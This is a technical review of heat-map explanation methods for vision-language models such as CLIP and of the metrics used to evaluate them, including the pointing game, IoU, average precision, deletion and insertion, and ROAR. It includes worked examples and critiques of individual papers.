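# Locating the image evidence used by vision-language models: multi-modal explanation methods and their evaluation

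## What it means to locate a model's evidence in an image

A vision-language model is a machine-learning system that takes an image and a text and returns either a score for how well they match or a written answer. People use these models to search photo collections, describe pictures and answer questions about medical scans. A score or one-word answer does not show which part of the image it is based on, so explanation methods try to identify that part. They usually produce a heat map, which assigns an importance value to each pixel or small square of the image and is laid over the picture in colour. Dang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Explainable and Interpretable Multimodal Large Language Models*, call this kind of after-the-fact analysis "explainability" and use "interpretability" only for internal structures that people can understand directly.

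A heat map can highlight the object a person would point to without showing which parts of the image the model used. This can happen because of how the model processes the image to produce its output, which differs between the two main designs.

### Dual encoders

The best-known dual encoder is CLIP (contrastive language-image pre-training). It has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector, a list of numbers. The model combines information from the image and text only at the end, when it compares these vectors. *Grad-ECLIP* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps for the common version, in which both encoders are transformers.

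The image encoder first cuts the image into patches. For example, an image of 224 by 224 pixels yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The encoder turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It also adds a class token, which does not correspond to any patch and gathers information about the whole image.

The tokens then pass through a stack of attention layers. For every token, a layer computes a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query stands for what a token takes in from the others, the key for what others can match it on, and the value for the content it passes along. The layer multiplies the class token's query with the key of each token, turns the results into positive weights that add up to one (the softmax function), and sums the values using those weights:

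$$o_{cls} = \sum_i \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{q_{cls}\,k_i^{T}}{\sqrt{C}}\right) v_i$$

Here *i* indexes the positions in the image and *C* is the length of the vectors. The layer adds the result to the class token, and the next layer repeats the operation. Patch tokens exchange information in the same way, so a patch token deep in the network keeps its place in the grid but also carries information from elsewhere in the image.

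After the last layer the model keeps only the class token. A linear projection turns it into the image vector $F_I$. The text encoder produces a text vector $F_T$ from the token that marks the end of the sentence, and the matching score is the cosine of the angle between the two:

$$S = \frac{F_I F_T^{T}}{\|F_I\|\,\|F_T\|}$$

The score is 1 when the image and text vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Training on image-text pairs from the web raises the score for matching pairs and lowers it for mismatched ones. Because the final patch tokens are not used to compute the score, a map that compares patch features directly with the text vector can highlight regions that had no influence on it. Zhao and colleagues make this objection to several earlier methods.

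### Generative models

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how a generative vision-language model maps each image patch to a visual token and passes these tokens to a language model in one sequence with the words of the question. The language model then writes the answer token by token, with each new token attending to everything before it. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) writes the task as $p(a \mid I, q)$, the probability of answer *a* given image *I* and question *q*, but this expression does not require the answer to depend on *I*.

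Liu and colleagues examined how far the attention weights of such a model can serve as a heat map of its evidence, using a dataset in which people had marked the region that holds the answer. Early layers attended mostly to the question, while deeper layers concentrated on the marked region, even when the model answered wrongly. Attention to the right region therefore does not establish that the content there decided the answer.

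Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) found a related result using a different method in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*. Across three models and twelve benchmarks, they could read the information needed for the correct answer from intermediate layers, but this information had little effect on the output until the final layers. A model can therefore contain visual information that its answer barely reflects.

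### Object, evidence and written box

Where a model "found" something in an image can mean at least three things. The first is the object's location, which people record as an annotated region by drawing a box or mask around the object. The second is the evidence location, the part of the image whose content affected the model's output. The third is the box a generative model produces when a user asks for the object's position.

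The written box is a further output, produced in reply to a further question, rather than an explanation. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-prediction residuals improve single-pass detection of wrong-object boxes*, studied models that write box coordinates as text. Depending on the model, 27.8% to 48.3% of errors were boxes on the wrong object, and 72.6% of those boxes covered another object that people had annotated. They also fitted a simple linear map that predicts a box from the model's internal state just before it writes the coordinates. The predicted box was much less accurate. On three of the models, it was right for 39% to 47% of items, against 85% to 88% for the written box. But when the written box was on the wrong object, the predicted box lay partway towards the right object. A model's text and its internal state can therefore give different locations for the same object.

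The evidence for an answer can also differ from an object because many questions are not about a single object. *VisualFLIP* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model when masking the task-critical box changes its predictions. On logic questions, the method did slightly worse than the standard training it extends. Those questions depend on a visible rule, such as a mirror axis or a sorting key, which a box around an object does not cover.

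*Don't Just Look, Intervene* (Jojic, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared the different kinds of region directly. Its method repaints one candidate region of an image at a time and measures how far a model's support for the correct answer falls. It selects the regions with the largest effect, then keeps only the overlap between two models' results. On 50 image-question pairs, the resulting masks had an average intersection over union (the shared area divided by the combined area) of 0.74 with hand-drawn masks. Boxes that three other models wrote when asked scored 0.20, 0.38 and 0.63.

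The 50 pairs behind those figures all come from cases where the search succeeded, but in the main run it produced labels for only 2,019 of 5,000 samples. Boxes also fit irregular shapes worse than pixel masks do. And since the boxes came from different models than the masks, the gap does not show that any one model misreports its own evidence. The procedure also made mistakes. When the question was whether an object casts a shadow, it sometimes marked the object but not the shadow. In counting questions, it could mark the background, because repainting the background can add new objects and change the count.

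### A boat and a tennis racket

A model's evidence for an object can lie outside that object. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) gives a clear example from image classifiers that predate today's vision-language models. It compares a neural network with an older type of classifier that summarises local texture in fixed sections of the image. On photographs of boats, the two scored 77% and 71% average precision, which gives little reason to suspect different strategies. Heat maps showed that the network relied on the boat's outline, while the older classifier relied on water in the lower part of the picture. The older classifier treated boats below the horizon as evidence against the label "boat" because they hid the water, and it labelled a shipwreck on land "aeroplane".

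This classifier identifies boats from the water around them, so a heat map of its evidence should cover the water, even though an annotated region around the hull correctly locates the boat. A vision-language model that also relies on the water might still write a perfect box around the hull if asked for one, because that request is for the boat's location rather than the model's evidence.

The boat result rests mainly on heat maps, with the shipwreck as a spot check. For horses, the same researchers edited the images, which gives much stronger evidence than a heat map alone. About a fifth of the horse pictures carried a copyright tag, and the older classifier relied on it. Cutting out the tag made the classifier miss the horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

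A generative model asked "Is there a tennis racket?" about a photograph of a tennis match may well box the racket correctly, but its answer "yes" may not depend on the image at all. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, traced this problem to an early question-answering dataset in which people wrote questions while looking at the picture, and so tended to ask about things that were in it. Questions beginning "Is there a clock" had the answer "yes" 98% of the time, and replying "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" scored 87%.

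Goyal and colleagues addressed this by pairing each question with two similar images that call for different answers. The accuracy of the best existing model fell from 60.4% to 54.2% on the new data, and that of a model given only the question fell from 48.2% to 41.4%. The gap between the two models stayed at about 12 to 13 points, which suggests that the image had contributed to the original result, but far less than the overall accuracy implied.

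Newer models have the same problem. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) withheld the images from four frontier models on six benchmarks, and the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy. That ratio is not corrected for lucky guesses, and it cannot show that the models ignored the images when they had them. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) used blank images to classify individual cases, and classed 18.6% of 9,000 model-question pairs from nine open-weight models as language shortcuts. When the image was blank, the Qwen3-VL models declined to answer in 93% to 98% of pairs, while Pixtral-12B gave an answer in 72%.

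A model can answer from the wording alone through more than one mechanism. *Mirage Probes* (Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models that answer from language habits without engaging their visual representations from models that build false visual content internally and answer as if it were real. In both cases, no region of the actual photograph serves as evidence, so the correct heat map would be blank.

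A model may have used part of an image even if removing that part doesn't change its answer. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan and Walter, 2026) found that removing a substantial fraction of the image tokens barely lowered scores on a widely used benchmark, but also that a model's internal support for the right answer can weaken while the answer stays the same.

### Plausibility and faithfulness

The numbers in a heat map are often attributions, which are shares of the output that a method assigns to individual inputs or groups of inputs. Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Lapuschkin and colleagues used, requires these shares to add up to the model's output, $\sum_p R_p = f(x)$. Other maps record sensitivity, which is how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. The two kinds of map can differ. In a network that plays the video game Breakout, relevance was concentrated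 on the ball, while sensitivity was highest beside it, where moving the ball would have changed the prediction most.

Both kinds of map can mislead in the tennis case. A method that must distribute the whole score over image patches attributes it to the image even if the score came entirely from the words. Researchers also commonly rescale each map to its own maximum before display, which makes faint values look strong.

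An explanation can therefore be judged by two standards. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". A heat map is plausible to the extent that it matches what people would mark, and faithful to the extent that it matches what the model used. The map over the water is faithful but implausible, while a bright spot on the racket is plausible but may be unfaithful. The 2020 paper calls an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful potentially the worst case, since it encourages people to trust the model without good reason.

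Plausibility is comparatively easy to measure because people can draw the region they expect, but there is no such reference for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on proxies. Each proxy makes its own assumptions, and the proxies' results can differ between tasks and models.

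### Ways of using more than one modality

A modality is a kind of input, such as image or text. Explanation methods described as multimodal may use modalities in quite different ways.

Some methods use the text as a query to select image regions. Grad-ECLIP, developed by Zhao and colleagues, produced different maps of the same photograph for different words. The map for "holding" centred on a person's hands, and the map for "standing" centred on the legs. The "standing" map also highlighted some sticks upright in the snow, which suggests that it reflected the model's associations and not only a person's idea of the word.

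Other methods explain the image and words jointly. The simplest produce two maps, one over the image patches and one over the words. For the text "a dog is playing with frisbee", Grad-ECLIP marked "dog" and "frisbee" as the important words and highlighted the matching areas of the image. More complex methods identify interactions, which are the effects a word and a region have together beyond the sum of their separate effects.

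Other methods refine the map using information from outside the model, such as anatomical knowledge or a person's gaze. This can make the map agree better with human annotations even though the model used the same evidence.

*Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (Agarwal, 2025) argues that explaining each modality alone systematically misdescribes a multimodal model. Its main example is a clinical system that receives a chest X-ray and a doctor's notes and returns "pneumonia". One tool colours the hazy areas of the lungs and another highlights "cough" in the notes. Both results look sensible to a clinician, but they don't show whether the model combined the haze with the symptom or ignored the X-ray and relied on "cough", a word that often accompanies pneumonia labels in training data.

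Agarwal therefore sets conditions for a multimodal explanation. Replace one modality *m*, say the image, with a neutral stand-in, and call the resulting change in output $\Delta f_m$ and the change in that modality's explanation $\Delta E_m$. There must be constants $\alpha_m > 0$ and $\beta_m \geq 0$ such that, for every input,

$$\Delta E_m \geq \alpha_m \Delta f_m - \beta_m$$

Keeping only the parts of the input that an explanation highlights should barely change the model's output, while removing them should change it markedly. Small changes to one modality should not substantially change the explanation of another.

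The inequality detects explanations that hide a real dependence on the image. It does not detect the opposite fault, as in the pneumonia shortcut, where the explanation highlights the lungs even though blanking the X-ray does not change the output. Agarwal also states in the text that the explanation should stay unchanged in that case, but the inequality cannot enforce this because it sets only a lower bound on how much the explanation changes.

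A map over the image alone can still show which parts of the image raise a given output when the text is held fixed. This is well defined for a dual encoder, and the maps for "holding" and "standing" show that the result can depend on the text even though the map covers only the image. It is a mistake, however, to read such a map as a measure of how much the image mattered. In the pneumonia case, replacing the X-ray with a blank one would show that without any joint explanation, unless the X-ray and the notes were each enough for the diagnosis.

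Agarwal's closing advice permits this, provided that users treat single-modality tools with scepticism, check them against one another and remember that they omit interactions. The reply does not address the part of the argument about omitted interactions. If haze on the lung counts towards pneumonia only because the notes mention a cough, two separate maps can mark both the haze and the cough and still leave out the dependence between them.

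## Comparing a heat map with an annotated region

The usual way to measure plausibility is to compare a heat map with an annotated region. Five measures are common, and they can rank the same two maps differently.

### Five measures

The image is divided into $N$ positions, either pixels or patches. Let $H_i$ be the heat map's value at position $i$, with negative values set to zero, and let $G$ be the set of positions inside the annotated region.

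The pointing game depends only on the highest value. A map passes if

$$\arg\max_i H_i \in G$$

and a method's score is the share of its maps that pass. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the test to compare how well different maps pick out a named kind of object in a crowded scene. A map with one bright spot on a dog's nose scores the same as a map that covers the whole dog.

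Relevance mass, which *Score-CAM* (2019) introduced as the energy-based pointing game, uses every value:

$$RM = \frac{\sum_{i \in G} H_i}{\sum_{i} H_i}$$

A map with 70% of its total inside the region scores 0.70, whether that 70% is spread over the whole object or concentrated in a single patch. Neither of these measures requires a decision about how bright a patch must be to count as highlighted, which is why Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) chose them in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*.

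Intersection over union (IoU) and pixel accuracy compare two regions, so they need a threshold $\tau$. The highlighted region is then $R_\tau = \{i : H_i \geq \tau\}$, and

$$IoU(\tau) = \frac{|R_\tau \cap G|}{|R_\tau \cup G|}, \qquad PA(\tau) = \frac{|R_\tau \cap G| + |\overline{R_\tau} \cap \overline{G}|}{N}$$

where the bar means "everything outside". IoU falls both when the map misses part of the object and when it spills over the edge. Pixel accuracy also gives credit for background left dark, so an empty map scores 0.95 on an object that fills 5% of the image.

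Average precision replaces the single threshold with all of them. Precision is the share of the highlighted region that lies on the object, and recall is the share of the object that the highlighted region covers:

$$P(\tau) = \frac{|R_\tau \cap G|}{|R_\tau|}, \qquad Rec(\tau) = \frac{|R_\tau \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad AP = \sum_l P(\tau_l)\,[Rec(\tau_l) - Rec(\tau_{l-1})]$$

The sum runs from the highest threshold to the lowest. Average precision depends only on the order of the values, so squaring every value in a map would change its relevance mass but not its average precision.

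### A worked example

In this example, an image is divided into 4 by 4 patches, and an object fills four of them. Map A has 0.40 on one object patch and 0.04 on each of the other fifteen patches. Map B has 0.15 on each of the four object patches, 0.20 on one patch outside the object, and the remaining 0.20 spread evenly over the other eleven. An even map, included for comparison, has the same value on every patch. The threshold for IoU and pixel accuracy is half of each map's maximum.

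| Measure | Map A | Map B | Even map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing game | pass | fail | passes 1 time in 4 if ties break at random |
| Relevance mass | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| IoU | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| Pixel accuracy | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
| Average precision | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.25 |

Only one patch of Map A exceeds the threshold of 0.20, which gives an IoU of 1/4. Map B has five patches above its threshold of 0.10, four of them on the object, which gives an IoU of 4/5. Map A scores better than Map B in the pointing game but worse on every other measure, and its IoU is no better than that of an uninformative map. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that different methods scored best on pointing and on IoU for ImageNet photographs.

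Which map is better depends on its purpose. Map B outlines the object better, but Map A could explain the model's output better if the model recognises the object by one detail. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) describes a method that searches for the smallest part of the image that matters to the classifier, and notes that the method should therefore not be expected to excel at localisation.

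Map A's average precision also depends on how the calculation treats ties, because fifteen patches share the same value. The score is 0.44 if all fifteen are counted at once, a perfect 1.00 if the object patches are listed first, and 0.40 if they are listed last. Coarse maps often contain ties, so the rule matters. *PCLM* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) states that it groups equal values for average precision and, for the pointing game, takes the first maximum, reading from the top left.

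### Choosing the threshold

Map B has an IoU of 0.80 only at some thresholds. At a threshold of 80% of the maximum, only the patch outside the object remains, so the IoU is 0. At 5%, the highlighted region is the whole image and the IoU is 0.25.

*Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right* (Choe, Oh et al., 2020) showed how such choices had misled research on weakly supervised localisation. In this task, researchers train a classifier on image labels alone, such as "duck", and then use its heat map to draw a box around the object. The standard method, class activation mapping (CAM), builds the map from the classifier's last layers. Researchers usually rescaled each map to between 0 and 1 and drew the box around the area above a fixed threshold, often 0.2. By 2019, newer methods had raised the reported share of bird photographs with both the right label and a good box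 from 49.4% to 62.3%.

Many of the newer methods spread the heat map over more of the object, for example by hiding parts of the training images. A more even map has more area above a fixed threshold, so its boxes grow even if it separates object from background no better than before. Choe and colleagues therefore gave each method its own best threshold:

$$MaxBoxAcc(\delta) = \max_\tau \frac{1}{M} \sum_{n=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[IoU\left(box(H^{(n)}, \tau),\, B^{(n)}\right) \geq \delta\right]$$

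Here $M$ is the number of images, $B^{(n)}$ is the annotated box in image $n$, and $box(H^{(n)}, \tau)$ is the tightest box around the largest connected area above the threshold $\tau$. The required overlap $\delta$ was 0.5. They used average precision for a dataset with masks.

Across three datasets and three network designs, the best of five newer methods beat CAM by an average of 0.2 percentage points. Choe and colleagues also gave every method the same number of annotated images for tuning, so the threshold alone does not explain why the newer methods' gains shrank. A simple model trained directly on those five or ten annotated images per class averaged 75.7%, compared with 63.8% for CAM.

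The later papers *MinMaxCAM* (2021) and *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) adopt these measures, using the best threshold for each method and averaging the results over required overlaps of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), explains that this averaging refines the evaluation because a single required overlap tests only one level of precision.

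However, finding the best threshold requires the boxes for the test images. In *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024) propose choosing it on separate images, with rough boxes that other models produce. CAM scored 70.4% on the bird photographs with real boxes at every step, 68.0% with rough boxes from CLIP, and 22.8% with rough boxes from an older method that groups similar pixels. Most of the loss with the older method came from the threshold, since the score was 61.2% when Murtaza and colleagues used that method's boxes to choose the model but real boxes to choose the threshold.

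They also recommend reporting the average IoU, because a pass mark counts a barely adequate box the same as a perfect one. In their ImageNet results, CAM had slightly more boxes above the pass mark than a method called Hide-and-Seek (64.1% against 63.8%), but a lower average IoU (57.9% against 58.5%).

A high score at the best threshold means that some cut-off of the heat map would outline the object. A person looking at the coloured overlay sees the map without that cut-off, and may see a quite different region.

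### Object size, patch size and centred photographs

For an even map, relevance mass, IoU and average precision all equal $|G|/N$, the object's share of the image. A randomly chosen point also passes the pointing game at that rate. If the object fills 60% of the image, an even map has a relevance mass of 0.60, the same as Map B's for an object that filled a quarter of the image. *Score-CAM* deals with this by leaving out images whose object fills more than half the picture. Reporting the score of an even or random map alongside the real result corrects for size without discarding images.

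Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle of the picture, and neither baseline corrects for this. Choe and colleagues tested a map that is the same round blob at the centre of every image. It scored 52.5% on ImageNet and 59.7% on the birds, against 63.5% and 68.8% for CAM. On the birds, 66% of the randomly chosen training settings they tried did worse than the blob.

Always pointing at the centre of the image also passes many pointing tests. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) reports that this baseline passed 69.6% of tests on VOC, a set of everyday photographs, and 42.4% on a harder subset, where the object fills less than a quarter of the image and another kind of object is also present. Extremal perturbation, an established heat-map method, reached up to 88.0% and 77.3%. Its lead over the centre point was thus about 18 percentage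 points on the full set and 35 on the harder subset, so a test set full of large, central objects can hide most of the difference between a good map and a trivial one.

Small objects raise a further problem because heat maps for vision-language models often have only one value per patch. If an object is exactly the size of one patch but is centered on the corner where four patches meet, the best region made of whole patches is all four, which has an IoU of 0.25. Moeller and colleagues reduce this problem by testing only boxes larger than one patch.

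Ye and colleagues measured the effect of patch size directly. Their method scores each CLIP patch by its similarity to a few example objects minus its similarity to the backgrounds of those examples. On VOC, its average precision was 0.73 over all targets but 0.44 over targets that fill less than 5% of the image, or fewer than ten of the 196 patches. Some of this drop comes from the measure itself, since a uniform map scores below 0.05 on such targets. But when they cut each image into nine overlapping windows, enlarged them and encoded each separately, average precision on the same small targets rose to 0.64. This procedure halved the width of a patch relative to the image.

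The windows also helped some other methods. Grad-ECLIP's average precision on the small VOC targets, for example, rose from 0.36 to 0.46. However, the combined map shows how CLIP matched nine enlarged crops with the text, while the score to be explained came from one pass over the whole photograph. A map can therefore localise better because it explains a different computation from the one that produced the score.

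### Several objects and absent concepts

A map that always highlights the most conspicuous object, whatever the text, can beat all of these baselines. Researchers can detect this failure by testing on images with several objects. *There and Back Again* (2020) describes the standard procedure: researchers make one map for each kind of object in an image and average the pointing accuracy over the kinds. Grids tiled from several photographs serve the same purpose.

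Moeller and colleagues used photographs with at least two different objects, each appearing once, and computed how much each caption word contributed to the match between image and caption through each object's bounding box. The contribution from the object the word named was positive in 97.1% of cases. The contribution from the other object was negative in 65.6%, so in about a third of cases the wrong object did not count against the match.

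They also examined the cases with a relevance mass below 0.2. About half showed things that often appear together, such as the contents of a bathroom or a baseball field. A low score here may mean that the map is poor or that the model has learned to treat the surroundings as evidence for the object, and the measure cannot distinguish between the two.

Another check is to request a heat map for something that is not in the picture. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* with their method, EZPC. It learns a matrix that converts CLIP's image and text vectors into scores for thousands of short descriptions, or concepts. Applying the matrix to each patch in a 7 by 7 grid gives a heat map for any concept. They took photographs of the indigo bunting, a blue bird, and compared the map for "a blue-gray body" with the map for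 "a red face".

The highest value lay on the bird in 96.7% of photographs for the present concept and 1.7% for the absent one. The latter is about one photograph, since the dataset averages 59 per species. Relevance mass was 0.51 for the present concept and 0.03 for the absent one. About half of the map's total therefore lay outside the bird even when the concept was present, which the pointing score does not measure. The IoU for the brightest 10% of patches was 0.42 for the present concept and 0.02 for the absent one. This threshold selects about five of the 49 patches, so if a bird covers fifteen, even a perfect map could not score above 0.33.

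The test rules out maps that highlight the bird whatever the text is. The 1.7% is hard to interpret, because random pointing would hit the bird more often unless the bird were tiny. EZPC's maps count negative values as zero, so some maps for "a red face" may have been blank. Under the tie rule that Ye and colleagues use, a blank map counts as pointing to the top left corner, where there is rarely a bird. Ozdemir and colleagues give no tie rule. Their result could come from blank maps, which would be correct, or from bright patches in the background, which would be wrong. The comparison also covers only one species and two concepts that they picked by hand.

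### From overlap to evidence

*Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a survey of explanation methods for object detectors, takes a higher relevance mass as a sign of "higher fidelity". This holds only if the model used the annotated region. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* (2024) argues that a detector may rely on things outside the box, in which case an accurate map of its evidence scores lower. Zhao and colleagues also decline to treat localisation scores as a measure of faithfulness.

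Choe and colleagues prove a version of this objection. Suppose every patch shows one cue, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water, and the heat map gives each patch the exact probability that an image with this cue is labelled "duck". A threshold can separate the duck from its background only if every cue on the duck has at least as high a probability as every cue in the background. In collections of duck photographs, water is more common than visible feet, so it can have the higher probability. In that case, any threshold low enough to include the feet also includes the water, and even an error-free map cannot achieve a perfect IoU. They suggest changing the training data, for instance by adding pictures of water without ducks, which would change what the classifier relies on.

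A high score for the EZPC maps does not establish which image evidence the model used. Like maps that compare patch features directly with the text vector, these maps leave out the attention weights, so a bright patch may have contributed little to the match. In a separate experiment with 5,000 images of everyday objects and animals, Ozdemir and colleagues tested whether EZPC relies on its concepts. Removing the ten most influential concepts from the score changed the predicted label in 16.9% of cases, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. This is good evidence that the ranking of concepts matters to EZPC's score, which agrees with CLIP's top label on 92.9% of such images. The experiment did not test whether the highlighted patches matter to EZPC's score or to CLIP's.

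Overlap measures test faithfulness when researchers know independently which region the model used, for instance because they built the images so that only one region could reveal the answer. That region then replaces the object as $G$, and the formulas stay the same.

Without such knowledge, a miss may deserve more attention than a hit. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) points out that a maximum outside the box may mean the classifier uses the background. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) accordingly pairs the pointing game with a test of whether the highlighted areas matter to the classifier. A map that fails the pointing game but does well on the second test suggests that the classifier has learned an effective cue that no annotator would have marked.

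## Testing whether the model relies on the highlighted region

To test whether a model relied on a highlighted region, researchers change that region, run the model again and see whether the output changes. They don't need an annotated region, but they do need a way to remove part of an image, which is not simple.

### Deletion and insertion

The deletion and insertion tests both rank the image's pixels or patches from the highest value in the heat map to the lowest. In the deletion test, researchers remove pixels in that order, one portion at a time, usually by covering them with a flat colour or a blur, and record the model's output after each removal. In the insertion test, they start from a blank or blurred image and restore the original pixels in the same order.

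Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, write the two scores as areas under a curve:

$$Del = \int_0^1 f(I \setminus I_k, T)\,dk, \qquad Ins = \int_0^1 f(I_\emptyset \cup I_k, T)\,dk$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, such as its confidence in an answer, $T$ is the text, $I_k$ is the top-ranked share $k$ of the image $I$, and $I_\emptyset$ is the blank image. If the map ranks the evidence first, the output falls early in deletion and rises early in insertion. A good map therefore has a low deletion score and a high insertion score. Many papers summarize the two as the insertion score minus the deletion score.

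Suppose an image is divided into four equal parts, and the model outputs 0.9 for the whole image and 0.1 for a blank one. The table shows the output as the parts are removed or restored, first in the map's order and then in reverse.

| Share removed or added | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.300 |
| Insertion | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.675 |
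| Deletion, reverse order | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.675 |
| Insertion, reverse order | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.300 |

Insertion minus deletion is 0.375 for the map and -0.375 for its reverse. A random ranking would average zero.

A random ranking scores zero only if the curves cover the whole image. Zhao and colleagues remove or add 0.5% of the pixels per step and stop after 100 steps, at half the image. In the example, stopping there gives the good map an average output of 0.475 on both curves, so its difference is 0, while its reverse has a difference of -0.75. A random ranking then scores below zero, because the deletion images still show at least half of the photograph and the insertion images show at most half. Four of the eight methods that Zhao and colleagues compared had negative differences on ImageNet photographs, but this does not mean they did worse than chance.

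The results also depend on which output is measured. Zhao and colleagues recorded the share of 50,000 photographs that CLIP still classified correctly. This share changes only when a wrong class overtakes the right one, so it misses smaller drops in support for the right class. Ky and colleagues show that both tests also fail when the text alone is enough to produce the answer, because the output then stays high however the image is changed.

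### Confidence drop and confidence increase

Two quicker measures need only one extra run of the model per image-text pair. Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, adapted them from image classification to CLIP in order to test their own heat-map method, M2IB. They multiply each pixel by its heat-map value, so that highlighted areas stay visible and the rest goes dark. For captions, they keep the half of the words with the highest values. If $o_i$ is the matching score of pair $i$ before this step and $s_i$ the score afterwards, then over $N$ pairs

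$$Drop = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\, o_i - s_i), \qquad Increase = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}(o_i < s_i)$$

For example, three pairs might have scores of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.32 before and 0.31, 0.25 and 0.32 after. Only the second pair's score fell, so the drop is 0.03/3 = 0.01. Only the first pair's score rose, so the increase is one in three. A low drop and a high increase count as good.

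Neither formula accounts for how much of the image the map keeps. A map that is bright almost everywhere hardly changes the image, so its drop is close to zero. If such tiny changes raise the score about as often as they lower it, its increase would be near 50%, higher than the 41.6% M2IB achieved on web photographs.

The names of these measures don't make clear whether a high or low score is better. Confidence drop should be small, because only the supposedly irrelevant parts of the image have been removed. The deletion test removes the highlighted parts first, so a large fall in confidence is good. But *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (Kowsar, Rezaei and colleagues, CVPR 2026 workshop) describes deletion as measuring "the resulting confidence drop", with lower values better. In deletion, it is the remaining confidence that should be low.

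The confidence increase of 42.13 that Imran and Lee (2025) report in *Multi-Modal Interpretability for Enhanced Localization in Vision-Language Models* is presumably the percentage of pairs for which confidence improved. They describe the metric as an improvement in confidence, which sounds like an amount, but their image results for the older methods are identical to those of Wang and colleagues, who report the percentage.

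Scores from different papers may not be comparable even when the formula, model and dataset are the same. *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) follows the setup of Wang and colleagues and reports almost the same image drop for M2IB (1.12 against 1.11), but a much larger one for plain gradient maps (10.44 against 1.99). The two groups probably computed or rescaled the gradient map differently, which affects the score because the metric multiplies the image directly by the map.

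### The unnatural-input objection

The main objection to all these tests is that a photograph with a quarter of its pixels replaced with grey is unlike anything in the model's training data. If the output score falls, the cause may be the missing evidence or the unfamiliar kind of image.

This matters more because removing the highlighted pixels makes the image stranger for some maps than for others. Removing scattered pixels leaves holes all over the picture, while removing a single block leaves the rest intact. The damage can therefore differ greatly between two maps even when the same number of pixels is removed and neither map has located the evidence.

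The removed region can be filled less conspicuously by blurring or inpainting. Blurring avoids hard edges but keeps colours and coarse shapes. If a classifier recognises boats by the water, a blurred sea may still be good evidence, so the output can stay high even though the map correctly highlights the water. Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the region with plausible new content. This produces a more natural image, but it requires a second model, and the result depends on what that model paints. In the counting questions of Jojic and colleagues, inpainting sometimes added objects.

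Another reply is to use only masks that keep most of the input, so that the image stays closer to a normal photograph. For this reason, FIxLIP, a method that attributes a match to pairs of words and image regions, gives more weight to masks that keep more of the input. The deletion test of Zhao and colleagues also removes at most half of the image, although their insertion test always hides at least half. When most of the image remains, however, the model can use what is left. If a photograph shows two dogs, covering one of them may not change the match with "dog", even if the model used both. Small removals also tend to have small effects, which take more images or more runs to distinguish from noise.

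The third reply is to retrain the model on images with the highlighted parts removed, so that it becomes familiar with the filling. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced this test, called remove and retrain (ROAR), in 2019. If the retrained model does much worse, the removed parts held information that the rest of the image could not replace.

Wang and colleagues applied a version of it to CLIP. They replaced the quarter of each image with the highest heat-map values by the average colour, trained CLIP further on 80% of their image-text pairs, and tested it on the other 20%. The score is the relative rise in the model's loss (its training error) compared with further training on intact images:

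$$ROAR^{+} = \frac{l_c - l_o}{l_o}$$

where $l_c$ is the loss after training on the corrupted images and $l_o$ the loss after training on the originals. For web photographs, removing the areas that M2IB highlighted raised the loss by 10.6%, compared with 1.6% to 7.7% for five other methods. For chest X-rays the figures were 38.7% and 3.5% to 25.5%.

These results favour M2IB, but they include no run with randomly chosen areas removed, so it is unclear how much of the rise would have occurred whichever areas were removed. The original ROAR also corrupts the test images, but Wang and colleagues left them intact so that every method would be tested on the same images. The model therefore trains on images with grey areas and is tested on images without them, which reverses the original mismatch. Because CLIP had already learned from a vast number of intact pairs, further training on at most 1,600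 damaged pairs can't show what a model would learn without the highlighted evidence.

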